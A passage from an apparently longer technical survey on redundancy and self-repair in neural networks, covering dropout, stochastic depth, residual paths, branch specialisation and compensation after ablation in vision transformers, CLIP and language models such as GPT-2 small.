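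Casper and colleagues left the original weights in place. They trained AlexNets on CIFAR-10 with and without dropout and deleted random units. Dropout, weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) each had only modest effects on how the numbers of prunable and redundant units grew with width. This need not conflict with the importance of weight decay for clones, because a unit can be prunable or redundant without meeting the stricter conditions for a clone. Doimo and colleagues obtained their clones without dropout.

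Results from Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout protects a network only against the amount of damage applied in training. They trained small MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In networks that had memorised shuffled labels, accuracy began to drop soon after the share of deleted units exceeded the dropout rate. This would be expected if the networks formed just enough redundant copies to tolerate the dropout used in training. The usual test, deleting a few units, would then apply the kind of damage that such networks tolerate best.

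### Skipping whole blocks

In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) introduced a way of training such networks in *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*. For every batch of training images, they skip a random selection of blocks. Leaving out the final ReLU of each block, the rule is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + b_l\, f_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the input to block *l*, $f_l$ is what the block computes, and $b_l$ is 1 if the block runs and 0 if it does not. When $b_l$ is 0, the input passes through unchanged. Early blocks nearly always run, and the chance of running falls steadily with depth, typically to one half for the last block. A network with 54 blocks then uses about 40 of them in an average training step. After training, all the blocks run, and the network scales each block's output by the probability with which it ran in training.

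The variance argument for dropout also applies to stochastic depth, but skipping a block removes all of its units at once, so copies within the same block don't protect the signal. If four units in the last block share a signal of 4, the whole signal vanishes in half of the training steps, and the variance is 16, as it was for a single unit. If four blocks that each run half the time each supply a quarter of the signal, the variance is 4. Unlike dropout, which favors copies within a layer, stochastic depth therefore favors copies in different blocks. A researcher who studies a network trained with stochastic depth should look for backups in other blocks, mostly among the later ones, which training skips more often.

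Later blocks also learn from inputs that lack an earlier block's output. They could in principle learn to supply what is missing, which would make them dormant backups.

In practice, stochastic depth seems to have little effect on tolerance. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single layers from trained residual networks. Stochastic depth improved resilience only slightly, because residual networks trained without it already survive most such deletions. Deleting one layer at a time is therefore not a sensitive test of what stochastic depth does.

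The comparison also measured classification error, which would be the same whether the other blocks already carried the signal (redundancy) or changed their output to make up for the missing block (compensation). Distinguishing these explanations would require training two copies of a network, one with stochastic depth and one without, deleting the same block from each, and measuring how the contributions of the later blocks change. This also matters for vision transformers, since many of their training recipes include stochastic depth.

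### Does dropout create dormant backups?

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training might have caused the backup heads that they found in the language model GPT-2 small.

Dropout may plausibly favor a dormant backup, a unit that supplies a signal only when another unit is missing, over two units that each supply part of the signal. Suppose that units A and B each drop out independently in half of the training steps, the correct signal is 4, and dropout's rescaling is ignored. If each unit supplies 2, the output is correct only when both are on, which happens in a quarter of the steps. If A supplies 4 and B supplies 4 only when A is missing, the output is correct unless both are off, so it is correct in three quarters of the steps. B has to be in a later layer than A to detect that A is missing.

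Dropout in a transformer often zeroes individual attention weights but does not usually delete a whole head. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token loses most of its output if dropout zeroes that weight. Later heads would have learned during training to compensate for this kind of loss.

The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which found that when an attention layer was ablated in a language model trained without dropout, another layer compensated. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, but it might still have produced or strengthened the backup heads in GPT-2 small. We can't determine how much dropout contributes by comparing the two models, because they also differ in size and training data, and one study ablated heads while the other ablated whole layers. Measuring dropout's contribution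 would require two copies of one model that differ only in dropout.

Researchers have made such comparisons in vision networks, but to study a different kind of redundancy, in which units carry the same information at the same time. Nanda and colleagues varied dropout in ResNet50, and Casper and colleagues varied it in AlexNet. Their results suggest that width affects this kind of redundancy much more than dropout does. Neither group ablated a unit and checked whether later ones became more active, which is what the hypothesis about GPT-2 predicts. These experiments therefore don't test whether dropout or stochastic depth creates dormant backups. Until someone tests this, training a vision transformer with dropout is no evidence that a circuit in it has a backup, and a network trained without dropout may still have backups.

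## Parallel branches and skip connections

Residual networks can lose a whole block and still classify images well, even if nothing in their training ever removed one. The likeliest reason is the skip connection, a bypass that carries each block's input forward unchanged. If $y_{i-1}$ is the input to block *i* and $f_i$ is the block's own computation, then

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

Deleting a residual block removes $f_i$ and leaves $y_i = y_{i-1}$, so the next block still receives everything the earlier blocks added. An ordinary convolutional network such as VGG has no bypass. Its output after three layers is $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$, so if the second layer is removed, the third receives the output of the first, an input it never received during training.

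When a block is deleted, the skip connection keeps the rest of the network running but does not replace what the block computed. If only block *i* detects wheels, deleting it removes the wheel signal.

### Counting paths

Substituting each block's equation into the next gives the output of a residual network with three blocks:

$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big)$$

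At each of the three blocks, information can go through $f_i$ or skip it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths from input to output. Deleting block 2 removes the four paths that go through it. The other four remain: one skips every block, one uses only block 1, one uses only block 3, and one uses blocks 1 and 3. In a network with *n* blocks, deleting one reduces the number of paths from $2^n$ to $2^{n-1}$.

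The equation has four terms, and it splits into eight separate contributions only if the blocks are linear. Suppose they are, and blocks 1, 2 and 3 multiply their input by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented numbers). With an input of 1, the paths contribute as follows.

| Blocks on the path | Contribution | Remains without block 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | No |
| 3 | 0.1 | Yes |
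| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | No |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.01 | No |

Deleting block 2 removes half of the paths but only 17% of the total output, which falls from 1.98 to 1.65. If block 2 multiplied its input by 10 instead, the same deletion would remove 91% of the output. Four paths survive in both cases, so the number of surviving paths doesn't determine how much of the output is lost.

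### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues introduced this way of counting paths and tested it by deleting layers. They trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, without stochastic depth or any other disturbance that might have made it more robust to missing blocks. For comparison, they trained a 15-layer VGG with 128 channels in every layer, so that when a layer was deleted, its input would fit the next layer.

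Deleting any one layer of the VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. In the residual network, deleting any one block made no noticeable difference, except for the few downsampling blocks, which shrink the grid of positions and increase the number of channels. Deleting one of those reduced accuracy modestly. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results, and the downsampling blocks again mattered more than the rest.

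Veit and colleagues then deleted several blocks at random. The error rose smoothly with the number deleted and was around 20% after ten deletions, compared with about 6% for an intact network of this kind. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, which is about a thousandth, although Veit and colleagues give the fraction as roughly a millionth. After 20 deletions, performance dropped severely.

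They also swapped random pairs of blocks of matching size, excluding the downsampling blocks. The error again rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled. This is harder to explain than survival after a deletion, because a block moved later in the network receives input from blocks that used to come after it.

More than 95% of paths through the network include 19 to 35 of its 54 blocks. To find which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal used to adjust each weight, along single paths of each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. After multiplying by the number of paths of each length, they found almost all of the gradient came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, which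 kept the paths short. Its error was 5.96%, not significantly different from the full network's 6.10%.

Short paths are more likely to avoid a deleted block. If *d* of *n* blocks are missing, the share of paths of length *x* that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

For 54 blocks, the formula gives these values.

| Blocks on the path | Surviving one deletion | Surviving ten deletions |
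|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 34% |
| 17 | 69% | 1.5% |
| 27 | 50% | 0.04% |

Veit and colleagues use this to explain why the network tolerates a few deletions but not 20. However, the gradient measures how much a path contributes to learning, which may differ from how much it contributes to the output for a given photograph.

### Ensemble or refinement?

Veit and colleagues concluded that a residual network behaves like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. Removing one member changes the average only slightly. They concede that the comparison is loose, because the paths through a residual network share blocks and are trained together.

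Abdi and Nahavandi (2016) support the ensemble account in *Multi-Residual Networks*. They put several computations side by side in each block, which gives a shallow network as many paths as a deep one. With ten computations per block, a 14-layer network had an error of 6.42% on CIFAR-10, close to the 6.37% and 6.61% of two 110-layer residual networks with the same number of weights. But an 8-layer network with four computations per block had 9.28% error, against 7.75% for an ordinary 24-layer network, even though it had $2^{12}$ paths and the 24-layer network had only $2^{11}$. They also didn't test what happens when paths are deleted, so the results don't show that the paths can replace one another, which isn't necessary for a network with many short paths to perform well.

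*On residual network depth* (2025) derives an explicit formula for the network as an ensemble of models of increasing complexity. Such a formula can show which terms are present, but whether one term can make up for another depends on the trained weights.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that a block in one of these supposed subnetworks can work when its input has changed because successive blocks refine a single estimate. The first block in a stage (a run of blocks between two downsampling steps) roughly estimates some features, and each later block improves that estimate. If a block is missing, the next one receives a slightly worse estimate of the same features and can still improve it. Blocks in one stage should also tolerate reordering, since they all read and write the same features.

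Both accounts therefore predict that a network will survive the loss of one block, as *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) points out. The accounts differ on what the remaining blocks do. Suppose the correct value of a feature is 8 and the estimate starts at 0. In one network, three blocks add fixed amounts of 4, 2 and 1, like independent members of an ensemble. In the other, each block adds half of the remaining gap, (8 − *y*)/2, to the current estimate *y*. With all three blocks intact, both networks reach 7.

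| Deleted | Fixed contributions | Refining blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 7 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Block 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Block 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 | 1 | 4 |

When block 2 is missing from the refining network, block 3 compensates by adding 2 instead of 1. Compensation also increases the joint loss. Deleting blocks 1 and 2 together causes a loss of 3, while the losses from deleting each alone add up to 2. If each block's contribution were fixed, the joint loss would equal that sum. A researcher can therefore distinguish compensation from fixed contributions by measuring the contributions of later blocks or the joint loss, but not by checking whether the network survives one deletion.

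### Evidence for refinement

Greff and colleagues tested one prediction of their account, that the estimates within a stage should be right on average from the start. They ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet and found that the average error was close to zero in the first three stages but not in the fourth. The spread of the errors also shrank from block to block, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody can observe the true value of a feature. If the stage's final output is used instead, the spread will usually shrink just because fewer updates remain.

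Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, looked at the direction in which each block moves the representation. If the blocks' outputs are small, the final loss is approximately

$$L(h_{\text{final}}) \approx L(h_i) + \sum_{j \ge i} f_j(h_j) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_j}$$

where $h_j$ is the input to block *j*. Training lowers the loss, so it should make each block's output point against the gradient. In four networks trained on CIFAR-10, it did, most strongly in the later blocks. But an ensemble member that adds evidence for the correct class would also lower the loss, so this result fits both accounts.

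Jastrzębski and colleagues deleted individual blocks from residual networks. In a network with ten blocks and no downsampling, deleting the first few blocks, especially the first, was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones had little effect, although each deletion halves the number of paths. The first block also changed the representation far more than later blocks did. They concluded that early blocks build a representation and later ones refine it. In a 110-layer network, late blocks mostly changed the answer on borderline images, where a shift of less than 10% in probability was enough to flip it. Accuracy over all images would therefore change little if such a block were deleted.

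Veit and colleagues could swap blocks only within a stage, because block sizes differ between stages. All the blocks of a standard vision transformer have the same size, so researchers can swap any two. *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs* (Jacobs, Fel and colleagues, 2025) divides the blocks of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, into a few consecutive phases with similar activations. Replacing a block with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, but replacing it with one from a different phase made the network collapse. Both replacements leave the number of paths unchanged, so the difference in results is some of the best evidence that blocks in a phase do related work.

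Jacobs and colleagues also trained copies of DINOv2 that reuse a few blocks many times. Copies with two and three distinct blocks reached 81.2% and 83.0% on ImageNet, compared with 84.5% for the original. *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) cautions that these copies still need several distinct blocks and do worse than the network they imitate. When Jacobs and colleagues slightly altered a vector partway through DINOv2, later layers on average moved it back towards its original path, as refining blocks would. However, a deletion can be a much larger change, and the class token became more sensitive to disturbances in late layers.

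A block that is applied repeatedly can do different work at different depths. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained a ViT-Base with one block applied 12 times and got 77.9% on ImageNet, against 78.9% for an ordinary ViT-Base trained the same way. In a narrower model the gap was ten points. The wide model's attention heads located objects best around the middle steps, and its accuracy stayed low until about the sixth step. So even with shared weights, an early step is not just a rougher version of a late one.

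The refinement account explains more of the deletion results, at least for later blocks. Neither account shows that any particular block has a backup.

### Deleting blocks from vision transformers

Vision transformers have skip connections around every attention and MLP block, but some tolerate the deletion of layers better than others. In *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, Viespoli and Nanni (2026) deleted whole layers (an attention block together with its MLP block) from four ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. They started with the layers that changed the direction of their input least, as measured by the cosine similarity between input and output.

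| Network | Layers | Intact accuracy | After deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 12 | 80.3% | 7 points lower without one layer, 3.3% without four |
| DeiT-Base | 12 | 81.8% | tolerates about twice as many deletions as ViT-Base |
| SwinV2-Base | 24 | 84.7% | declines after a few deletions |
| DINOv2-Giant | 40 | 86.5% | keeps 98.4% of its accuracy without ten layers |

ViT-Base and DeiT-Base have the same architecture, and therefore the same number of paths, and differ only in their training. So skip connections make it possible for a network to survive losing layers, but how many it can lose depends on what the layers learned.

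Viespoli and Nanni chose ten DINOv2 layers that barely changed the direction of their input. The network may have survived without these layers because the layers did little, so the result does not by itself show that other layers took over their work.

Oddly, removing ten whole layers from DINOv2 did less harm than removing only ten attention blocks, which left 83.7% of its accuracy, or only ten MLP blocks, which left 89.5%. The rankings pick different layers in each case, which may explain some of this. An MLP block may also partly cancel the output of the attention block before it, so that keeping either one without the other does harm. A circuit that includes half of such a pair would look essential in an ablation even if the pair contributed little.

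In *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?*, Zhang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) tested directly for interactions in three transformers that estimate camera positions and 3D structure from several photographs of a scene. Each has 36 or 48 layers after an initial image encoder, and the researchers deleted every possible run of consecutive layers, 3,018 runs in all. The networks tolerated long deletions early in these layers and shorter ones near the end, but deletions that spanned the middle were more disruptive.

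They then deleted an early run together with another run. The second run's deletion added nearly the same damage as when they deleted it alone, with a correlation of at least 0.97. If the second run had been a backup for the first, deleting it should have done more damage once the first was gone. A network can evidently tolerate losing layers in two places without either set compensating for the other. This holds for runs within the two tolerant regions and on measures of geometric accuracy. Individual heads could still compensate for each other within a deleted run.

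### Branches that divide the work

The blocks of a residual network run in sequence, but some networks also have parallel branches. Each of InceptionV1's nine main layers runs four branches on the same input and stacks their output channels. If one branch fails, the other three still work, but whether the branches are redundant depends on what they have learned.

Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that parallel branches often learn different kinds of features. The original AlexNet split its early layers into two groups to train on two graphics processors, and the groups exchanged no information until after the second layer. In the first layer, one group learned black-and-white detectors for stripes and edges, and the other learned detectors for broad patches of colour. The same specialisation appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the first layers of other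 architectures in two, or train on Places instead of ImageNet.

In InceptionV1, the branch with 5 by 5 filters is the smallest and often the most specialised. In mixed3a it has 32 of the 256 units, including all nine that distinguish black-and-white from colour. In mixed3b it has 96 of the 480 units, including all 30 that Voss and colleagues classed as related to curves. If each of the 30 had been placed at random, the probability of all of them falling in this branch would be less than 1 in $10^{20}$. Filter size can't fully explain this grouping, even if larger filters suit curves, because the 5 by 5 branch of mixed3a, a neighbouring layer with similar features, contains no curve detectors.

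They suggest that a feedback loop during training causes this specialisation. Until the branches merge, early units in a branch can only help later units in the same branch, so once a branch starts to detect colour, training favours more colour detectors there. *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) also notes that branches specialise without a routing function to assign images to them. Voss and colleagues found a similar separation between colour and black-and-white in the weights of ordinary, unbranched layers, so the branches may only make an existing division visible. Residual blocks can specialise too, particularly in very deep networks, which is another reason not to treat the paths through a residual network as interchangeable.

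If AlexNet lost its colour group, the edge group could not supply the missing colour information. The network might still classify photographs of zebras accurately, because shape and stripes are enough to identify them. That would show that it can recognise zebras without colour, but not that the edge group had taken over colour detection. Branch specialisation is also incomplete, since the curve features that Gorton found in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer extend into other branches.

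Like a duplicated detector, a parallel branch can act as a backup only if it carries the missing information on the images where the deleted branch mattered, and if later layers use that information towards the same answer. Parallel branches read the same input and receive nothing from each other, so one can't become more active when the other is deleted. A branch can therefore help only if it was already carrying the signal, so it can't be a dormant backup.

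## How later layers make up for a deleted component

Unlike a parallel branch, a later layer can respond to the loss of a unit, because the unit contributes to the sum that the layer takes as input. If a researcher deletes a wheel detector halfway through a vision transformer, every later block receives a different vector and may add a different vector to the sum. Changes that restore part of what the ablation removed are compensation, which language-model researchers usually call self-repair.

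Researchers look for compensation by measuring how later units' contributions change after an ablation, because an active duplicate contributes the same amount before and after.

### Measuring the response

In a transformer, each logit is close to a sum of terms, one for every head and MLP block. A unit's direct effect is its own term in that sum. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define

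$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's logit and ΔDE is the change in the ablated unit's direct effect. In their example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is therefore −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

An active duplicate scores zero on this measure. If two heads each add 2 to the car logit, deleting one lowers the logit by 2, which equals the deleted head's direct effect.

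Direct effect works best as a measure of importance for late units. An early wheel detector may affect the output only through later units, in which case its direct effect is close to zero even if the network depends on it heavily.

### Rescaling by layer normalisation

Layer normalisation can offset part of an ablation's effect even if no attention head or MLP block changes its output. A transformer normalises the residual stream vector before each block and again before computing the logits, by subtracting the vector's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If an ablation shortens the vector, the divisor is smaller, so the remaining components' contributions are scaled up.

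Suppose the final vector has two perpendicular parts, one of length 4 that points towards the correct class and one of length 3 that does not. The whole vector has length 5, and normalisation divides by this length, giving a class signal of 4/5 = 0.80. An ablation then shortens the class part by 2. The vector's length falls to √(2² + 3²) = 3.61, and the class signal falls to 2/3.61 = 0.55. If the divisor had stayed at 5, the signal would have fallen to 0.40, so rescaling recovers 39% of the loss.

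Rushing and Nanda give the general formula for an ablation that affects only the final vector:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where *S* is the divisor before the ablation and *S′* the divisor after it. Even a small change in the divisor can matter because it applies to the whole logit. If the correct logit is 15 and the deleted head had a direct effect of 0.5, a ratio *S*/*S′* of 1.02 limits the drop to 0.21, which repairs more than half of the loss.

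The final rescaling can't correct a wrong answer, because it multiplies every class's signal by the same factor. If "minivan" overtakes "sports car" after an ablation, rescaling only widens the lead. It can hide damage to the margin between classes but has almost no effect on accuracy. Normalisation before earlier blocks can change the answer, because those blocks process the rescaled vector nonlinearly.

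Many convolutional networks, including the standard ResNets, use batch normalisation instead:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ come from the current batch of images. At test time, the network uses stored averages of both, so all four constants stay the same whatever the researcher deletes. In the example above, the class signal would fall to 0.40. Rescaling therefore can't explain why a ResNet with batch normalisation survives an ablation.

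### Opposition that weakens

Some later components counteract the output of an earlier one. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net gain of 0.3*x*. If a researcher deletes the earlier component, the later one no longer subtracts 0.7*x*, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. Rushing and Nanda call the subtraction erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

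Whether this counts as a repair depends on what the drop in the logit is compared with. The drop was much smaller than the deleted component's direct effect, but exactly equal to the combined contribution of that component and its opponent.

### Dormant backups

In the toy network with a dormant backup, B = relu(*x* − A), deleting A raised B from 0 to 4.

The table compares this network with two others. In each, A adds 4 to the car logit, and one later unit provides everything else.

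| Later unit | Its contribution before | Its contribution after | Fall in the logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active duplicate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Opposing unit | −3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Dormant backup | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Only the dormant backup takes over A's function, so a network with an opposing unit can show a large self-repair and still have no second way of detecting cars.

### Compounding damage in MambaVision

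Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, looked for compensation in the MambaVision family of image classifiers. Each block moves information between positions with either an attention mixer or a Mamba mixer, which scans the positions in order and carries a running state. The smallest model, MambaVision-T, has six mixers of each type in its last two stages and classifies 82.19% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly.

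Mean-ablating one mixer lowered accuracy by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points. Any disturbance of the same size at the same place might lower accuracy as much, so Kousar and Zia asked how much of the drop came from losing the mixer's computation. Mean ablation adds a change to the residual stream equal to the mixer's average output minus its actual output. As a size-matched control, they added the same change with its channels shuffled. For example, a change of (3, 0, −1) might become (−1, 3, 0), which is just as large but no longer reflects the mixer's computation.

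In MambaVision-T, the shuffled controls did almost the same damage as the real ablations, with an average difference of 0.016 points across the 12 mixers. The most damaging deletion caused a loss of 1.13 points, and the shuffled controls for that mixer caused a loss of 1.29. That mixer would rank as the most important in the model by single ablations, mainly because the network is sensitive to any disturbance at that depth.

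In two attention-only classifiers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, some real ablations caused larger drops than their controls, by up to 4.2 and 1.0 points respectively. The shuffled controls can also be too harsh, because shuffling may move large values into channels that normally hold small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the controls caused a 10.1-point drop and the real ablation only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control on MambaVision-T that kept each channel's magnitude and flipped signs at random. It gave nearly the same average result as shuffling.

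They then deleted all the mixers of one type together and compared the joint loss with the sum of the single losses.

| Mixers deleted from MambaVision-T | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Joint loss ÷ sum | Same ratio for aligned controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Mamba mixers | 1.06 points | 3.90 points | 3.67 | 1.62 |
| Six attention mixers | 2.96 points | 20.58 points | 6.96 | 2.52 |

If two mixers write in similar directions, deleting both pushes the residual stream twice in nearly the same direction. Two pushes of length 1 add up to 2 if they are aligned, but only 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Shuffling each mixer's change separately would destroy the alignment and make the control too mild, so Kousar and Zia also ran aligned controls, which used one shuffle for all the deleted mixers in a stage. Across three sizes of MambaVision, the ratios ranged from 3.67 to 8.44 for the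 real deletions and from 1.39 to 2.52 for the aligned controls.

Of the 66 possible pairs of mixers in MambaVision-T, nine did significantly more damage when deleted together than when deleted separately. All nine were pairs of the same type of mixer, and seven were direct neighbours. But when Kousar and Zia ran aligned controls for the four strongest pairs, only one pair, the first two attention mixers of the third stage, still did significantly more damage than its control. Most of the apparent interaction between two mixers came from two large shifts in the same direction.

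Kousar and Zia describe the group result as compensation, but they inferred this from accuracy and did not measure what the surviving mixers contributed. Spare margin could produce the same pattern. In the toy network whose units each supplied half of the car logit, the answer survived the deletion of either unit but not of both, even though neither unit changed its contribution. The aligned controls don't rule out spare margin, because a shuffled change is unlikely to point against the correct class as consistently as a real one. Duplicates that were already active could also explain the result.

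The experiment shows that groups of mixers contribute much more than single ablations reveal, but it does not show that later mixers respond to the loss of earlier ones. Kousar and Zia also caution that each stage of MambaVision puts its Mamba mixers before its attention mixers, so an apparent difference between the two types may be due to depth. They tested one family of hybrid models and only one trained copy of each size.

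### A whole layer of CLIP neurons

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They studied the MLP neurons in CLIP's image network and compared two ways of removing a layer.

After an ordinary mean ablation, all later layers recompute their outputs. Gandelsman and colleagues call the resulting change the indirect effect. The second-order effect instead covers only the part of a neuron's output that passes through later attention heads and then directly to the final representation. Its calculation uses the attention weights from the intact network, so a researcher can replace that part of the representation with its mean without changing any other contribution.

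Ablating all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model in the ordinary way left ImageNet accuracy at 52.3%, while replacing only their second-order effects left it at 29.6%. The ordinary ablation also cut the neurons' routes through later MLP blocks, so it removed more of their influence, yet it did less damage. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair.

The changes in the later layers seem to have helped on balance when those layers could recompute. Duplicates that were already active can't easily explain this gap of 22.7 points, because those in the same layer disappear in both tests and those in other layers keep contributing in both. The final normalisation can't explain it either, since it hardly changes the ranking of the classes.

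The experiment does not identify those changes. Later attention heads may have moved their attention to other image patches, later MLP neurons may have stopped opposing the deleted signal, or dormant backups may have become active. Gandelsman and colleagues did not analyse how neurons affect one another, though they note that a neuron that writes towards "frog" might suppress one that writes towards "dog". If CLIP contains such pairs, deleting the "frog" neuron would end this suppression. Dormant backups become active in the same way, but the "dog" neuron would support a different answer from the deleted neuron.

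A neuron's second-order effect also differs from its indirect effect, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The second-order effect is significant for less than 2% of images, and one direction captures 48.2% of its variance. One direction captures only 11.0% of the variance in the indirect effect, so an ordinary ablation is a much less consistent measure of what a neuron does.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

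Researchers have traced compensation to particular units mainly in language models. The best-known case is the circuit Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". Three name-mover heads near the end of the network attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output.

When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that had contributed little to the answer began to copy the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. They also found two negative name movers, which attend to the same name but lower its logit, and speculated that this might limit the model's loss when its answer is wrong.

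Backup heads and negative heads both respond when the name movers are ablated. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured every later head's direct effect before and after the ablation and calculated its share of the total change. The two negative heads, which had been opposing the answer, accounted for 39% of the self-repair, even though this is the example that made backup heads well known.

Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads also copy names in more general text, so they are not always dormant. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the earlier name movers normally read, the backup heads began copying names on the original task too. This suggests that both kinds of head respond to the same cue, and that the earlier heads usually remove it before the later ones can act. This pattern resembles the refinement account of residual networks. But Rushing and Nanda note that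 some heads with more basic functions do not seem to have such backups, so refinement can't be a general rule.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues gave their 7-billion-parameter language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about the sport an athlete plays, and resample-ablated one whole layer at a time. They then measured how each ablation changed every later layer's direct effect on the model's original top answer.

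In one example, ablating attention layer 18 greatly increased the direct effect of attention layer 20, while most other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the response was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An ordinary ablation of a layer with a direct effect of 10 would then lower the logit by only about 3.

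After ablations of earlier layers, most of the later layers' response came from attention. After an ablation of layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from MLP layers that opposed the answer less. A single figure for self-repair therefore combines the effect of a layer that may have taken over some of the ablated layer's work with the effect of layers that only opposed the answer less.

These experiments do not show that the replacement layer does the same job as the original. Attention layer 20 raised the correct logit, but McGrath and colleagues point out that it may not have restored the features that the ablated layer supplied to other layers.

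### How much is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda extended these measurements from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from layers to single heads. In several language models, they resample-ablated heads and studied each one on the 2% of words and word fragments where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many late heads, but it rarely made up for the full loss, and it varied so much that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction.

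Some of the repair came from rescaling. Ablating one head of the small model Pythia-160M shrank the final divisor in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The vector usually becomes shorter because the deleted output pointed partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Across many layers, rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda limited each value to between 0 and 100%, and they treat the average as a sign that rescaling matters rather than a precise estimate.

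Researchers traced part of the remaining repair to small groups of MLP neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons. Many of these neurons had been counteracting the head's effect. But the neurons differed from one text to another. For one head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that most often ranked among the ten largest repairers did so in only 16% of cases, so this head had no fixed backup that worked for every input and could be deleted along with it.

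### Does the network react, or was the coupling there all along?

An ablation gives only two points, the later unit's contribution before and after. A unit that switches on when a signal disappears can look the same as one that always responds in proportion to that signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, separated the two by changing the signal in steps. They argue that apparent self-repair is a fixed coupling that was present before the ablation:

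$$\text{contribution} = \text{own} + \text{gain} \times \text{dose}$$

The dose measures how much of the earlier unit's normal signal remains. Ahmad and colleagues had a language model label pairs of statements, one true and one false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an earlier neuron's activity is 8 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. On the true statement, setting it to 8 is a dose of 1, setting it to 2 is a dose of −1, and setting it to the midpoint, 5, is a dose of 0. Suppose also that a later neuron's own contribution is 1 and its gain is −3.

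| Value put into the earlier neuron | Dose | Later neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no ablation) | 1 | −2 |
| 5.6 (average over many statements) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 5 (midpoint) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (value on the false statement) | −1 | 4 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −1.67 | 6, if the line continued |

The later neuron opposes the correct answer in the intact model and supports it after each ablation, but its own contribution and its gain never change. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay. Zero ablation can also do more than remove information. In the table, it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than an actual false statement does.

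Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models from different families and found in each a core of one or two neurons that strongly affected the verdict. Replacing the core's value with its value from the opposite statement reduced the model's total effect on the verdict by 52.7% to 56.6%. They then chose other directions, including single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. At several doses of the core intervention, they measured how much the margin fell when they replaced each direction's value in the same way.

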